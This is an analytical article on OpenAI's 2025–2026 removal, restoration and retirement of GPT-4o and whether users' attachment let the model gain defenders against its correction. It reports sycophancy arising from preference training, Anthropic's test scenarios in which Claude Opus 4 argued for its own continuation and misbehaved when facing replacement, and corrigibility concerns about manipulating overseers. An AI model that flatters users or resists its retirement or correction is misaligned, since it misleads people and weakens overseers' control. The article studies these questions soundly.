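# The 2025 GPT-4o retirement backlash and whether a model's users can become advocates against its correction

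## GPT-4o, model replacement and the idea of indirect advocacy

GPT-4o is a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to text. The American company OpenAI released it in May 2024 and used it as the standard model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, for more than a year. In August 2025 OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT to make way for a newer model, GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they thought of GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026 and did not reverse that decision, although a user campaign called Keep4o, after its hashtag, was still campaigning for the model in October. The episode raises the question, for AI safety researchers, of whether a model can gain human defenders against its own correction without ever arguing for itself.

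### The model and its manner

The "o" in GPT-4o stands for "omni". According to OpenAI's launch post of 13 May, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), a single neural network handled text, images and sound. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode had passed speech through three separate models, so the main one could not detect tone of voice or produce laughter. GPT-4o could answer a spoken remark in about a third of a second, roughly the pace of human conversation. Both free users and subscribers got it. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) counted 451 days as ChatGPT's default, up to 7 August 2025, and 641 days from its release to its retirement from the app on 13 February 2026. Excluding the original ChatGPT model, no other default had lasted as long.

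Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, they train a network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled way of talking to people. That comes mostly from the second stage, post-training. In the standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two or more replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each reply a score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean an even chance and a wide gap means the rater will almost certainly prefer the higher-scoring reply. The developer then adjusts the chat model over many rounds so that its replies score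 higher. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company's safety report on the model, says that OpenAI aligns the model "to human preferences" during post-training.

If raters tend to prefer warm replies, warmer replies score higher and the model becomes warmer, even if nobody instructs it to. If they also prefer agreement and praise, the procedure can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. A rating records what someone liked on reading a reply, and people can like a reply that doesn't help them. Wu recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering.

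During testing in 2024, OpenAI noticed that people might bond with the model. Some users spoke to it as if they had a relationship with it, saying things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI judged these cases benign but wanted to study what happened over longer periods. It also warned that a model that remembers details about its user could foster dependence.

### What replacing a model involves

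A language model consists of its weights, the stored numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the weights can run it. "Removing" a model can therefore refer to several different actions by a company.

A developer can retrain a model, changing its weights but keeping its name. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in the spring of 2025, so a person who talked to it that summer was using a different version from the one launched in May 2024.

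Model replacement can change which model answers in an app and leave the old weights untouched. ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o this way in February 2026. Their old conversations stayed, but newer models took over the replies, according to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside customised assistants until 3 April. The replacement had partly begun in September 2025, when ChatGPT's router, the component that decides which model answers a message, could start passing sensitive or emotional conversations to another model even if the user had selected GPT-4o.

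OpenAI can also close access through the API, the paid interface that outside programmers use to put models into their own products, which has its own timetable. The API offers snapshots, which are fixed versions with a date in the name. OpenAI's *Deprecations* list gives removal dates of 17 February 2026 for chatgpt-4o-latest, the counterpart of the model in ChatGPT, and 23 October 2026 for the first snapshot, from May 2024. OpenAI plans to shut down the last two dated snapshots of the main model on 14 January 2027, though some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after that. Wu points out that the company had never issued a snapshot of the 2025 versions. After February 2026, programmers could therefore get only 2024 versions of GPT-4o.

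Deleting the weights is the irreversible step in retiring a model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), OpenAI's rival Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Keep4o supporters have asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in October, in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), that OpenAI had not responded.

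### Corrigibility, correction and retirement

The power to alter or withdraw a model is also the basic safeguard against one that turns out to behave badly. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". They worried that most goal-directed systems would not do so by default. A system that maximises some measure of success will usually score higher if it keeps running with that measure intact, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown or alteration, and to deceive the people in charge if that helps. They asked at least four things of a corrigible system:

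- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
- It preserves their ability to correct or shut it down, even as it creates new systems or modifies itself.

The ban on manipulation matters most for GPT-4o. Arbital, an online encyclopedia with an entry on corrigibility, puts particular emphasis on deception about features that might lead a system's operators to modify it. Soares and colleagues list psychological manipulation of the programmers as one way a system might keep them from pressing a shutdown button. But they caution that an action can make shutdown less likely without being manipulative. For example, a system that takes extra care to build safe components may correctly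 persuade its programmers that it doesn't need correcting.

Both accounts are about the overseers, the people entitled to decide on a model's correction. For GPT-4o, that chiefly means OpenAI. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks its own rules above outside developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. So users can steer a conversation, but they do not decide whether a model stays in service. The same document commits the company to keeping humanity in control of how AI behaviour is shaped. Users are part of humanity, so a complaint from them is hardly an intrusion in itself.

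A correction is a change to a model, or its replacement, that the overseer makes because it judges, rightly or wrongly, that the model's behaviour is faulty or harmful. A retirement is the withdrawal of a model from a service for any reason, including cost. Soares and colleagues describe shutdown as "a brute form of correction", but companies shut down many models for reasons other than faulty behaviour. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes the practice of retiring old models to the cost and complexity of keeping them available. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give limited usage as the reason for dropping GPT-4.5 and o3 from ChatGPT later that year. In the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI corrected GPT-4o without retiring it.

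GPT-4o's retirement is harder to classify as a correction. OpenAI (2026) named no fault in the model when it announced the retirement on 29 January 2026. It wrote that newer models now offered the personality and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Yet Wu notes that OpenAI had earlier listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. OpenAI may therefore also have had a safety reason for the retirement, alongside the commercial one it published.

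### Direct and indirect advocacy

Direct advocacy is a model's own statements or requests in favour of its continuation. Anthropic reported an example from fictional test scenarios in which its model Claude Opus 4 faced being taken offline and replaced by another model. Claude argued for its continued existence, mostly by ethical means, but when the scenario left it none, it misbehaved in ways the company found concerning. Developers can search transcripts for such behaviour and train against it.

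Indirect advocacy is pressure on the overseer from people who want to keep a model because of their experience using it, whether or not the model asked for their help. The term covers protests by a user in love with a persona (the stable character a model presents in conversation, often with a name the user chose) and by a novelist who found GPT-4o better at brainstorming. It doesn't cover a petition signed on principle by someone who never used the model. The model need not intend anything, and its defenders may have a good case.

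VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, a trade-press report, attributed a version of this idea to unnamed researchers. In their account, training on human feedback gave GPT-4o an attentive, soothing style. People who liked the style used the model more and became more likely to campaign for it, until it seemed to be defending itself "through human intermediaries". The idea's most prominent proponent was an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon. In November 2025 he called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. He later apologised for the phrasing but stood by the reasoning, and he regarded the campaign as a symptom of the model's fault. VentureBeat offered no measurements for any step in this account, so it is best read as a hypothesis.

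Little evidence supports the more sinister version of this idea, in which GPT-4o cultivated defenders in order to survive. At launch, OpenAI rated the model a medium risk for persuasion but a low risk for autonomy. Apollo Research, an outside group, used agent tasks and question-and-answer tests to measure how well it could reason about itself and others. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o was strong at answering questions about other people's beliefs but weak at applying such reasoning as an agent, and that Apollo thought it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Those tests covered the 2024 model, and they don't rule out the possibility that training a model to give replies people like produces defenders as a by-product.

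### What the claim needs

For GPT-4o to be a case of a model gaining defenders against its own correction, four things have to be true:

1. The model's behaviour produced attachment, an emotional bond with that particular model or persona, as distinct from reliance on it for work.
2. Attached users pressed OpenAI to keep it.
3. Their pressure changed OpenAI's decision.
4. The decision they changed was a correction.

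Experiments are the best evidence on whether a model's behaviour causes attachment, because researchers can vary how it talks and hold the rest constant. Users' accounts can show only that the bonds exist and what they feel like. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the Keep4o backlash, quotes a user whose companion, Rui, existed only in GPT-4o, and another for whom a new model was like "meeting a new person". These users may have come looking for a companion, or grown used to one over many months, and their posts cannot separate these causes from the effect of the model's tone. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and three rival models had similar profiles of humanlike behaviour, and that all four validated the user in more than half of their messages. If the rivals talked much the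 same way, GPT-4o's long run as the default may account for a good part of the devotion. However, the test dates from February 2025, before that spring's updates.

Posts, petitions and surveys are evidence of who pressed OpenAI to keep GPT-4o. The pressure itself is easy to document. Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup*, a newsletter issue from the day of the final retirement, describes supporters flooding the chat during a podcast appearance by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and overwhelming a livestream he had held the previous October. By October 2026, 量子位 reported, one petition had 23,930 signatures. But we can't tell from a signature why someone signed, and a person who has lost a working routine can protest as loudly as one who has lost a companion. The most helpful studies therefore sort people by their reasons. Attached users can also respond without protesting. Quiroz-Gutierrez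 (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described people making substitutes, which puts no direct pressure on OpenAI.

The timeline and OpenAI's own account are unusually good evidence of whether the pressure worked. OpenAI wrote that it brought GPT-4o back after "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users", two of its paid tiers, who wanted more time to move their work and preferred the model's style and warmth. It added that this feedback also shaped the successor models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite the petitions.

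The evidence on whether the decision was a correction consists of OpenAI's stated reasons, safety tests that compare GPT-4o with its replacements, and the lawsuits over harm to users. All four conditions also have to hold for the same decision. The April 2025 rollback was clearly a correction, but OpenAI carried it through. Users did reverse the August 2025 removal, but if OpenAI removed GPT-4o only to simplify its product, then some customers got a discontinued product back and nobody obstructed a correction.

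## The record of the removal, the reversal and the final retirement

### Removal and return in August 2025

On Thursday 7 August 2025 OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users, free and paying, to GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-5 became the default model for everyone who logged in. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced OpenAI's list of the eight models it was retiring, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o3. Each account lost these models when it received GPT-5, with no notice period, and GPT-5 took over the user's old GPT-4o conversations. Programmers kept their access through the API. Wu records that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch demonstration, so the company doesn't seem to have expected users to grieve.

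OpenAI made an exception for its $200-a-month Pro plan. Pro subscribers could still select GPT-4o, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI keeps GPT-4o active and doubles GPT-5 usage for some users* (2025), while subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could not.

According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025), people on Reddit complained that GPT-5 lacked GPT-4o's personality, gave short answers and failed at tasks the older model had handled, and that they reached usage limits too quickly. Part of the trouble was technical, because GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a group of models and the router that chose between them was down for much of launch day. Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

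Altman and his colleagues took questions on Reddit on Friday 8 August. At first he said only that OpenAI was looking into letting Plus users keep GPT-4o and wanted more data on the tradeoffs, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman addresses ‘bumpy’ GPT-5 rollout, bringing 4o back* (2025). Just before noon in California he wrote, "ok, we hear you all on 4o," and said OpenAI would bring the model back for Plus users and watch how much they used it before deciding how long to support it. In a post on X the same day, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman listed the offer alongside a repaired router, doubled GPT-5 limits for Plus and clearer labelling of which model was answering.

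Plus subscribers got GPT-4o back over the weekend, at first behind a setting for older models, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. On Tuesday 12 August Altman announced that it was back in the main menu for all paying users, and that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever withdrew the model again. This included users on the Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise and Edu plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. A separate setting restored o3, GPT-4.1 and some other models. GPT-4.5 stayed limited to Pro users because it needed so many graphics processors. On 15 August OpenAI gave GPT-5 a warmer default personality after users complained that it seemed too reserved.

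Free users got the warmer GPT-5, but BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reported that they could not use GPT-4o or any other older model, and that their GPT-5 limits did not rise with those of paying customers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users, of whom about 5 million reportedly paid. On those figures, the August removal was final for more than 99% of ChatGPT's users unless they subscribed.

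| Date | Free | Plus | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 7 August 2025 | Default model | Default model | Default model |
| 7 August 2025 | Not available | Not available | Optional |
| Weekend of 9–10 August | Not available | Optional, behind a setting | Optional |
| From 12 August | Not available | In the main menu | In the main menu |
| From 13 February 2026 | Not available | Not available | Not available |

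### Why OpenAI reversed

Altman's best-known statement on the subject combines two explanations, emotional attachment and disrupted work. In an X post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he wrote that some people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. He added in brackets that "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake". OpenAI's January 2026 account also combines the two.

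Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave more detail in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, an interview with Heath for The Verge's podcast Decoder, recorded within a week of the launch. Turley said that OpenAI had removed the old models for simplicity and that it "definitely wasn't a cost thing". He argued that most people found it exhausting to choose between models. He said OpenAI had known that its heaviest users felt differently, so it had let Pro subscribers keep the old models, but it had underestimated how many such users were on cheaper plans.

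Turley also said he was surprised by how strongly people felt about one model's personality. But when Heath read him posts from people who felt they had lost their only friend, he called such bonds a side effect that OpenAI needed to study, and did not cite their distress as a reason for bringing GPT-4o back. At a dinner with reporters on 14 August, described in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, Altman said that only "a very small percentage" of users had relationships of this kind with a model.

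The order in which OpenAI restored its models gives a clue to its motives that doesn't depend on its executives' honesty. Altman promised GPT-4o by name on 8 August, and four days later OpenAI put it in the main menu while leaving o3 and GPT-4.1 behind a setting. People used those two models for reasoning and coding, so OpenAI had as much reason to hurry with them if it wanted only to repair broken workflows. GPT-4o evidently mattered more. One likely reason is that users were fond of its manner, but it had also long been the default, so more people had built their routines around it.

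The lack of warning made both kinds of loss worse, and it was the fault OpenAI's executives admitted most plainly. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake, and Turley said it had been "a miss" not to keep GPT-4o available at least for a while. Turley wanted to give ChatGPT users a timetable like the one business customers and API developers already had. He hadn't decided how long GPT-4o would stay, and said he would love to keep it if there was no major reason to retire it.

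The faulty router and the tight usage limits explain some of the users' anger but less of OpenAI's reversal. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported that many people blamed the router for the failed launch, and that users resented losing control over which model they got. OpenAI dealt with these complaints separately, by fixing the router and raising the limits. Altman announced those measures in the same post as GPT-4o's return, so he presumably didn't think they would be enough. Still, a smoother launch might have produced a smaller protest, because GPT-5 seemed stupid on its first day and made the older model look better.

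Kevin Okemwa suggested in Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* that OpenAI might have withdrawn GPT-4o and then put it behind a $20 subscription to win more subscribers. The paid-only return fits this theory, as does Altman's announcement that OpenAI would put paying customers ahead of free ones when sharing out its computing power. But a deliberate ploy would have risked existing revenue. OpenAI also took GPT-4o away from Plus customers, who were already paying, and one of the Reddit users Okemwa quoted was cancelling a subscription.

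A simpler explanation is that OpenAI didn't want to lose subscribers. Five million people paying $20 a month would bring in $100 million a month, and in the first days nobody could know how many would leave. No executive gave this as a reason, though they would be unlikely to say so publicly. Turley said that usage and growth looked good, and Altman told the reporters at the dinner that API revenue had roughly doubled in 48 hours. But API revenue comes from software developers, so it is weak evidence of whether people were cancelling ChatGPT subscriptions.

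Heath asked why OpenAI would pay to run an old model if removing it hadn't hurt the numbers. Turley conceded that there was a cost, but said a good product has to serve both the average user and the most demanding one, and that usage data may not show how the latter feel. A month later, OpenAI responded similarly to complaints about Standard Voice Mode, an older way of talking to ChatGPT aloud. It had planned to retire the feature after 30 days' notice, but postponed the change on 9 September because some users had said the voice was special to them. GPT-4o's return therefore looks like part of a wider habit of giving way when a vocal group of customers dislikes a change and a delay is feasible.

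OpenAI's statements of August 2025 suggest that it restored GPT-4o both because it regretted removing the model so abruptly and because it recognised that some customers preferred the model's style. Users attached to the model were clearly among those who pressed for its return, but the statements don't show that they could have got it back on their own.

### Routing sensitive conversations

Paying users had GPT-4o back, but the router could soon send their messages to another model. OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025 that some sensitive conversations would go to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. According to 量子位, users noticed late that month that another model was answering when they discussed their feelings. They started a new petition demanding that OpenAI stop passing off other models as GPT-4o. Turley confirmed on X on 27 September that ChatGPT could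 switch models partway through a conversation on "sensitive and emotional topics", and described this as a safety measure.

The complaint that OpenAI had acted in secret is only partly fair, because it had announced the router almost four weeks earlier. But ChatGPT didn't notify users of the routing during conversations. On 3 October OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked". In the same entry, it said the router would now send distressed users of GPT-4o to GPT-5 Instant, the quicker version of GPT-5, instead of to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress.

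This dispute fits the claim about indirect advocacy more closely than the August one does. OpenAI overrode GPT-4o, citing safety, in the emotional conversations that attached users valued most. Those users protested, and OpenAI gave a public explanation but continued the routing.

### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It argued that its newer models now met the needs that had led it to restore GPT-4o. Users could also adjust how warm and enthusiastic the replies were. A week before the announcement, OpenAI had made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default.

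In its announcement, OpenAI treated GPT-4o as a special case in a routine set of retirements. On the same day, it also retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the original GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o in August. Users had been told to move to the warmer successors, but OpenAI withdrew one of these, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o.

Paying users had 15 days' notice. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) reported subscribers' frustration and recalled Altman's assurance that they would get "plenty" of warning. He had never said how much that meant, but Turley had told Heath that OpenAI would want to give people a heads-up, just as it did in the API. The company's current API policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models. Two weeks was short by that standard, though users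 had received no notice in August.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that supporters of GPT-4o flooded the chat during Altman's podcast appearance on 6 February, and that a presenter told him thousands of messages about the model were arriving. Altman did not discuss the retirement, but he said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" and that people now had to worry about them more.

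Supporters also returned to the Change.org petition *Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT*. It dates from April 2025, four months before the first removal, and asks OpenAI to keep the model in both ChatGPT and the API. The January announcement pushed the number of signatures past 20,000. Some people posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions, but nobody has published a count, so the financial effect is unknown. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) predicted on 12 February that the removal would probably be permanent, and OpenAI removed the model the next day as planned.

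### What "0.1% of users" means

OpenAI gave no head count to go with its figure of 0.1% of users a day, and it did not say which users it had counted. Quiroz-Gutierrez started from an estimate of 100 million daily users:

0.001 × 100,000,000 = 100,000 people a day

This is the more natural reading, because it compares people who chose GPT-4o on a given day with everyone who used ChatGPT that day. But the daily total is an estimate. OpenAI's published figure, from September 2025, was more than 700 million weekly users, and 0.1% of that is 700,000. The true number probably lies between these two estimates, and even the lower one is about four times the number of signatures on the petition.

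Most of the people in the denominator couldn't have chosen GPT-4o. Free users had lost it in August, and paying users got GPT-5 or one of its successors by default. A petition of 2 February 2026, which asked OpenAI to release the model's weights, objected to the figure on these grounds. It added that ChatGPT had been automatically switching people to GPT-5 for months, so they had to keep switching back by hand.

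The share of paying customers who used the model would be a fairer measure of demand. If there were still 5 million of them, the number SiliconANGLE had reported in August, then 100,000 daily users would be 2% and 700,000 would be 14%. The number of subscribers may well have grown by February, which would lower both shares. Even so, far more than 0.1% of the people who could choose GPT-4o used it on a given day. The 0.1% figure also leaves out anyone who used the model once or twice a week but not on the day OpenAI counted.

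None of this makes the figure false, and it is the right one for a company deciding how to use its computers and staff, whatever the reason so few customers use the model. But it can't show that the public had lost interest in GPT-4o, because OpenAI caused most of the decline when it stopped offering the model to free users and gave everyone else a new default.

### Why protest worked in August and failed in February

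The organised campaign for GPT-4o was larger around the final retirement, which it failed to prevent, than in August 2025, when it won the model's return. Wu found that posts with the #keep4o hashtag reached their highest level around the final retirement, above the August peak. A hashtag count understates the wider August protest, much of which took place on Reddit and came from people angry about GPT-5 in general.

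The February backlash had less support than the one in August. In August OpenAI had upset several groups of customers at once, including people who had hit a usage limit or received poor answers because of a broken router. Bringing back GPT-4o was a quick way to satisfy many of them during a bad launch. By February OpenAI had fixed the launch faults and raised the limits, and most people had spent six months with other models. Most of those who still objected wanted GPT-4o in particular.

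OpenAI also had much less revenue at risk than in August, when all 5 million reported subscribers had just lost a familiar product or seen it change. If 100,000 people had each cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year, roughly 0.1% of the $20 billion in annualised revenue it had expected to reach by the end of 2025. With 700,000 cancellations, the loss would have been $168 million, still under 1%. These sums exclude customers on more expensive plans.

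Meanwhile, keeping the model had become riskier. Families had begun suing OpenAI in August 2025, and in November plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits in its January announcement, so any influence they had on the decision is an inference.

Altman promised less in August than many supporters thought. On the day he gave way, he said OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep GPT-4o, and 9to5Mac reported that the company still meant to retire it eventually. In February OpenAI retired the model, citing low usage. The August protest therefore postponed the retirement by 190 days, for paying customers only, which was a smaller change to OpenAI's plans than the word "reversal" implies.

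### The campaign and the API since February 2026

On 28 February 2026 more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with placards and several hundred paper cranes. In October the campaign trended again on X. According to 量子位, the campaign had first demanded the model's return to ChatGPT, but later asked only that its weights be preserved. The outlet wrote that the movement's only victory came in August 2025.

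By then supporters were also watching the API. The May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o was one of seventeen model identifiers that OpenAI had scheduled to shut down on 23 October, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). In mid-November it was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming removals.

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down the last two dated snapshots of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, three months later. Its policy, stated on the same page, is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable. OpenAI cites neither reason for GPT-4o, and it is retiring GPT-4.1 on the same day with the same notice. On 30 October, a developer complained on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown was coming "without required notice". The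 date had not changed by 4 December, when Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) included it in a checklist for developers.

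## What the protesters said: studies of posts and surveys

People who wanted to keep GPT-4o wrote tens of thousands of public posts about it, and several researchers have sorted those posts by the reasons people gave. Their results help show whether the protesters were attached to the model or relied on it for work, and whether attached users pressed OpenAI to keep it.

### Attachment and work in the first week

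Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, collected English-language posts on X with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and then brought it back. For the paper *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, two people read all 1,482 posts and marked each one for ten kinds of dependence on the model. They found emotional attachment in 402 posts (27%), practical dependence in 192 (13%) and both in 93 (6%), while 59% of posts fitted none of the ten categories. Of the 598 posts that were replies, nearly half went to Altman's account or OpenAI's.

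The 13% figure for practical dependence overstates how many people complained about effects on their work. It includes 143 posts coded as "personal relevance", which Lai defined as feeling valued, validated or understood. Only 55 posts, fewer than 4% of the total, mentioned productivity or automation. The 27% figure for attachment is probably too low because it leaves out the most common category, 489 posts (33%) whose writers treated GPT-4o as more than a tool and expected it to understand their feelings. If those posts count, at least a third of the sample expressed some attachment.

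These are percentages of posts, and a few people wrote a large share of them. Of the 381 accounts in the sample, more than half posted only once, but the ten busiest wrote 28% of the posts. The coders also found some categories hard to apply. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two coders, is 0 when they agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.68 for treating the model as a companion but only 0.35 for personal relevance.

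Attachment may have been more common among Japanese users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English comments from 8 and 9 August, more than 90% of them from X. Attachment appeared in 58 of the Japanese comments (78%) and 29 of the English ones (38%), an odds ratio of 5.88 (95% confidence interval 2.86 to 12.09). English speakers more often joked, insulted somebody or criticised the company. Naito attributed the contrast to a Japanese tendency to define oneself through relationships, but did not test that explanation.

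Naito searched for terms such as "4o" instead of the campaign's hashtag, which brought in people outside the campaign. But Naito doesn't explain how these 150 comments were chosen from the thousands posted. Naito and OpenAI's GPT-5 coded them separately, and Naito settled the disagreements. Unclear cases went to the more emotional category. Because an unclear emotional tone was more common in Japanese, this rule probably widened the gap. Naito reported a kappa of 0.82, but the two coders disagreed on 27 of the 150 comments. That is 82% agreement before correcting for chance, which implies a kappa of about 0.7.

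Naito concluded from these comments that attachment shortens the period in which a developer can change a model without strong resistance. This conclusion is close to the claim about indirect advocacy. But two days of comments can't show how long the resistance lasted or whether it affected what OpenAI did.

### The loss of choice

Many people complained about how OpenAI had made the decision. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," wrote one user in Lai's sample. Psychologists use the term reactance for people's efforts to regain a freedom they feel is being taken away. If reactance explains the protest, the sudden removal of any heavily used product might have provoked something similar, and GPT-4o's manner would matter less.

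Lai tested this idea with lists of words and phrases. Lai used one list to grade how strongly a post described a loss of choice, from a change "without warning" to having "no option" to being "forced". Lai used a second to find protest about rights, with words such as "democracy" and "voice", and a third to find protest about grief and betrayal, with words such as "friend" and "soul".

| Language about lost choice | Posts | Posts with rights-based protest | Posts with grief-based protest |
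|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only implied | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Rights-based protest appeared in 27.7% of posts that described any loss of choice and 14.9% of the rest, a risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) of 1.85. For posts with explicit or coercive language, the ratio was 2.05. Both confidence intervals lie above 1, the value that would mean no difference. Explicit or coercive language had no clear link to grief-based protest, with a ratio of 1.12 and a confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.96.

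The higher ratio comes entirely from the coercive posts, because those with merely explicit language were no more likely than others to mention rights. The 51.6% is 16 of 31 posts. Some of these may have matched both lists automatically, because "removed without consent" counted as coercive language and "consent" counted as rights-based protest. Lai also drew the hypothesis from reading the same posts later used to test it, and described the jump as suggestive.

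The word lists also caught only about 12% of the posts in which human coders had seen an explicit or coercive loss of choice, so roughly 300 such posts ended up in the comparison group. The human coding is better evidence for reactance. Lai did not report how many posts the coders marked for any loss of choice, but the published accuracy figures imply about 45%, which is more than the share expressing attachment under either definition above.

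Reactance and attachment can also reinforce each other. Lai used the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, leaving a service, and voice, trying to change it. A user who believes a companion exists only in GPT-4o can't take it to a competitor, so complaining to OpenAI is the only way to get it back. Lai called this "platform-bound companionship" and suggested that developers offer archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry a relationship over to a new model. Some users tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere, but few of the posts discussed moving.

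The larger hashtag campaign of February 2026 happened despite advance notice, which suggests that the shock of a sudden removal was not its only cause. Reactance may still have contributed, because users had no say in the decision.

### Reasons and demands over eight months

Wu collected 61,846 original posts that used the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to pick out the 57,419 posts clear enough to analyse and to label each one's main theme, any reasons for keeping GPT-4o and any demands.

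The most common theme was OpenAI's handling of the dispute and whether people could trust the company (15.3%), followed by users' own experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%). Campaigning accounted for 10.9%, rights and the governance of AI for 9.7%, and the model's distinctive qualities for 9.5%. Changes to the model's behaviour made up 7.9%, and the way OpenAI managed the transition made up 6.7%. Another 2.3% were mainly about alternatives, and the remaining 22.8% had no clear theme.

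About 40% of the analysed posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. A post could have up to two reasons, so the shares in this table add up to more than 100%.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of the 22,879 posts that gave reasons |
|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | 36.7% |
| Interaction style and quality of replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29.2% |
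| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and a history of working together | 11.4% |
| Other | 1.6% |

Trust and relational continuity, the category closest to attachment, was the most common reason, but it appeared in only 14.6% of all the analysed posts. About 54% of the posts that gave reasons cited the relationship, the model's style or both. People often mentioned the two together, although preferring a style is not the same as being attached. Of those who cited personalised support, 63% also cited trust or the relationship. As in Lai's sample, practical benefits alone explain little of what people wrote.

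| Demand | Share of the 27,560 posts that made demands |
|---|---|
| Accountability from OpenAI | 46.3% |
| Restored or continued access | 42.1% |
| An end to changes in the model's behaviour | 20.8% |
| More control for users | 19.8% |
| An end to stigma | 12.9% |
| Rights and welfare of users or AI | 12.2% |
| A fairer transition | 11.6% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use | 3.5% |
| Other specific demands | 1.4% |
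| Compensation or other redress | 1.1% |

The 5,746 posts that opposed changes in the model's behaviour are the clearest evidence here of users resisting a correction. These changes included the router and other safety measures, but also some unrelated to safety. Only 12% of the posts mentioned trust or the relationship, while 39% cited the lack of an equivalent model and 30% the quality of the replies. People who explained their opposition usually argued that the product had got worse. Users attached to the model might argue that too, so we can't determine their motives from the reasons they gave.

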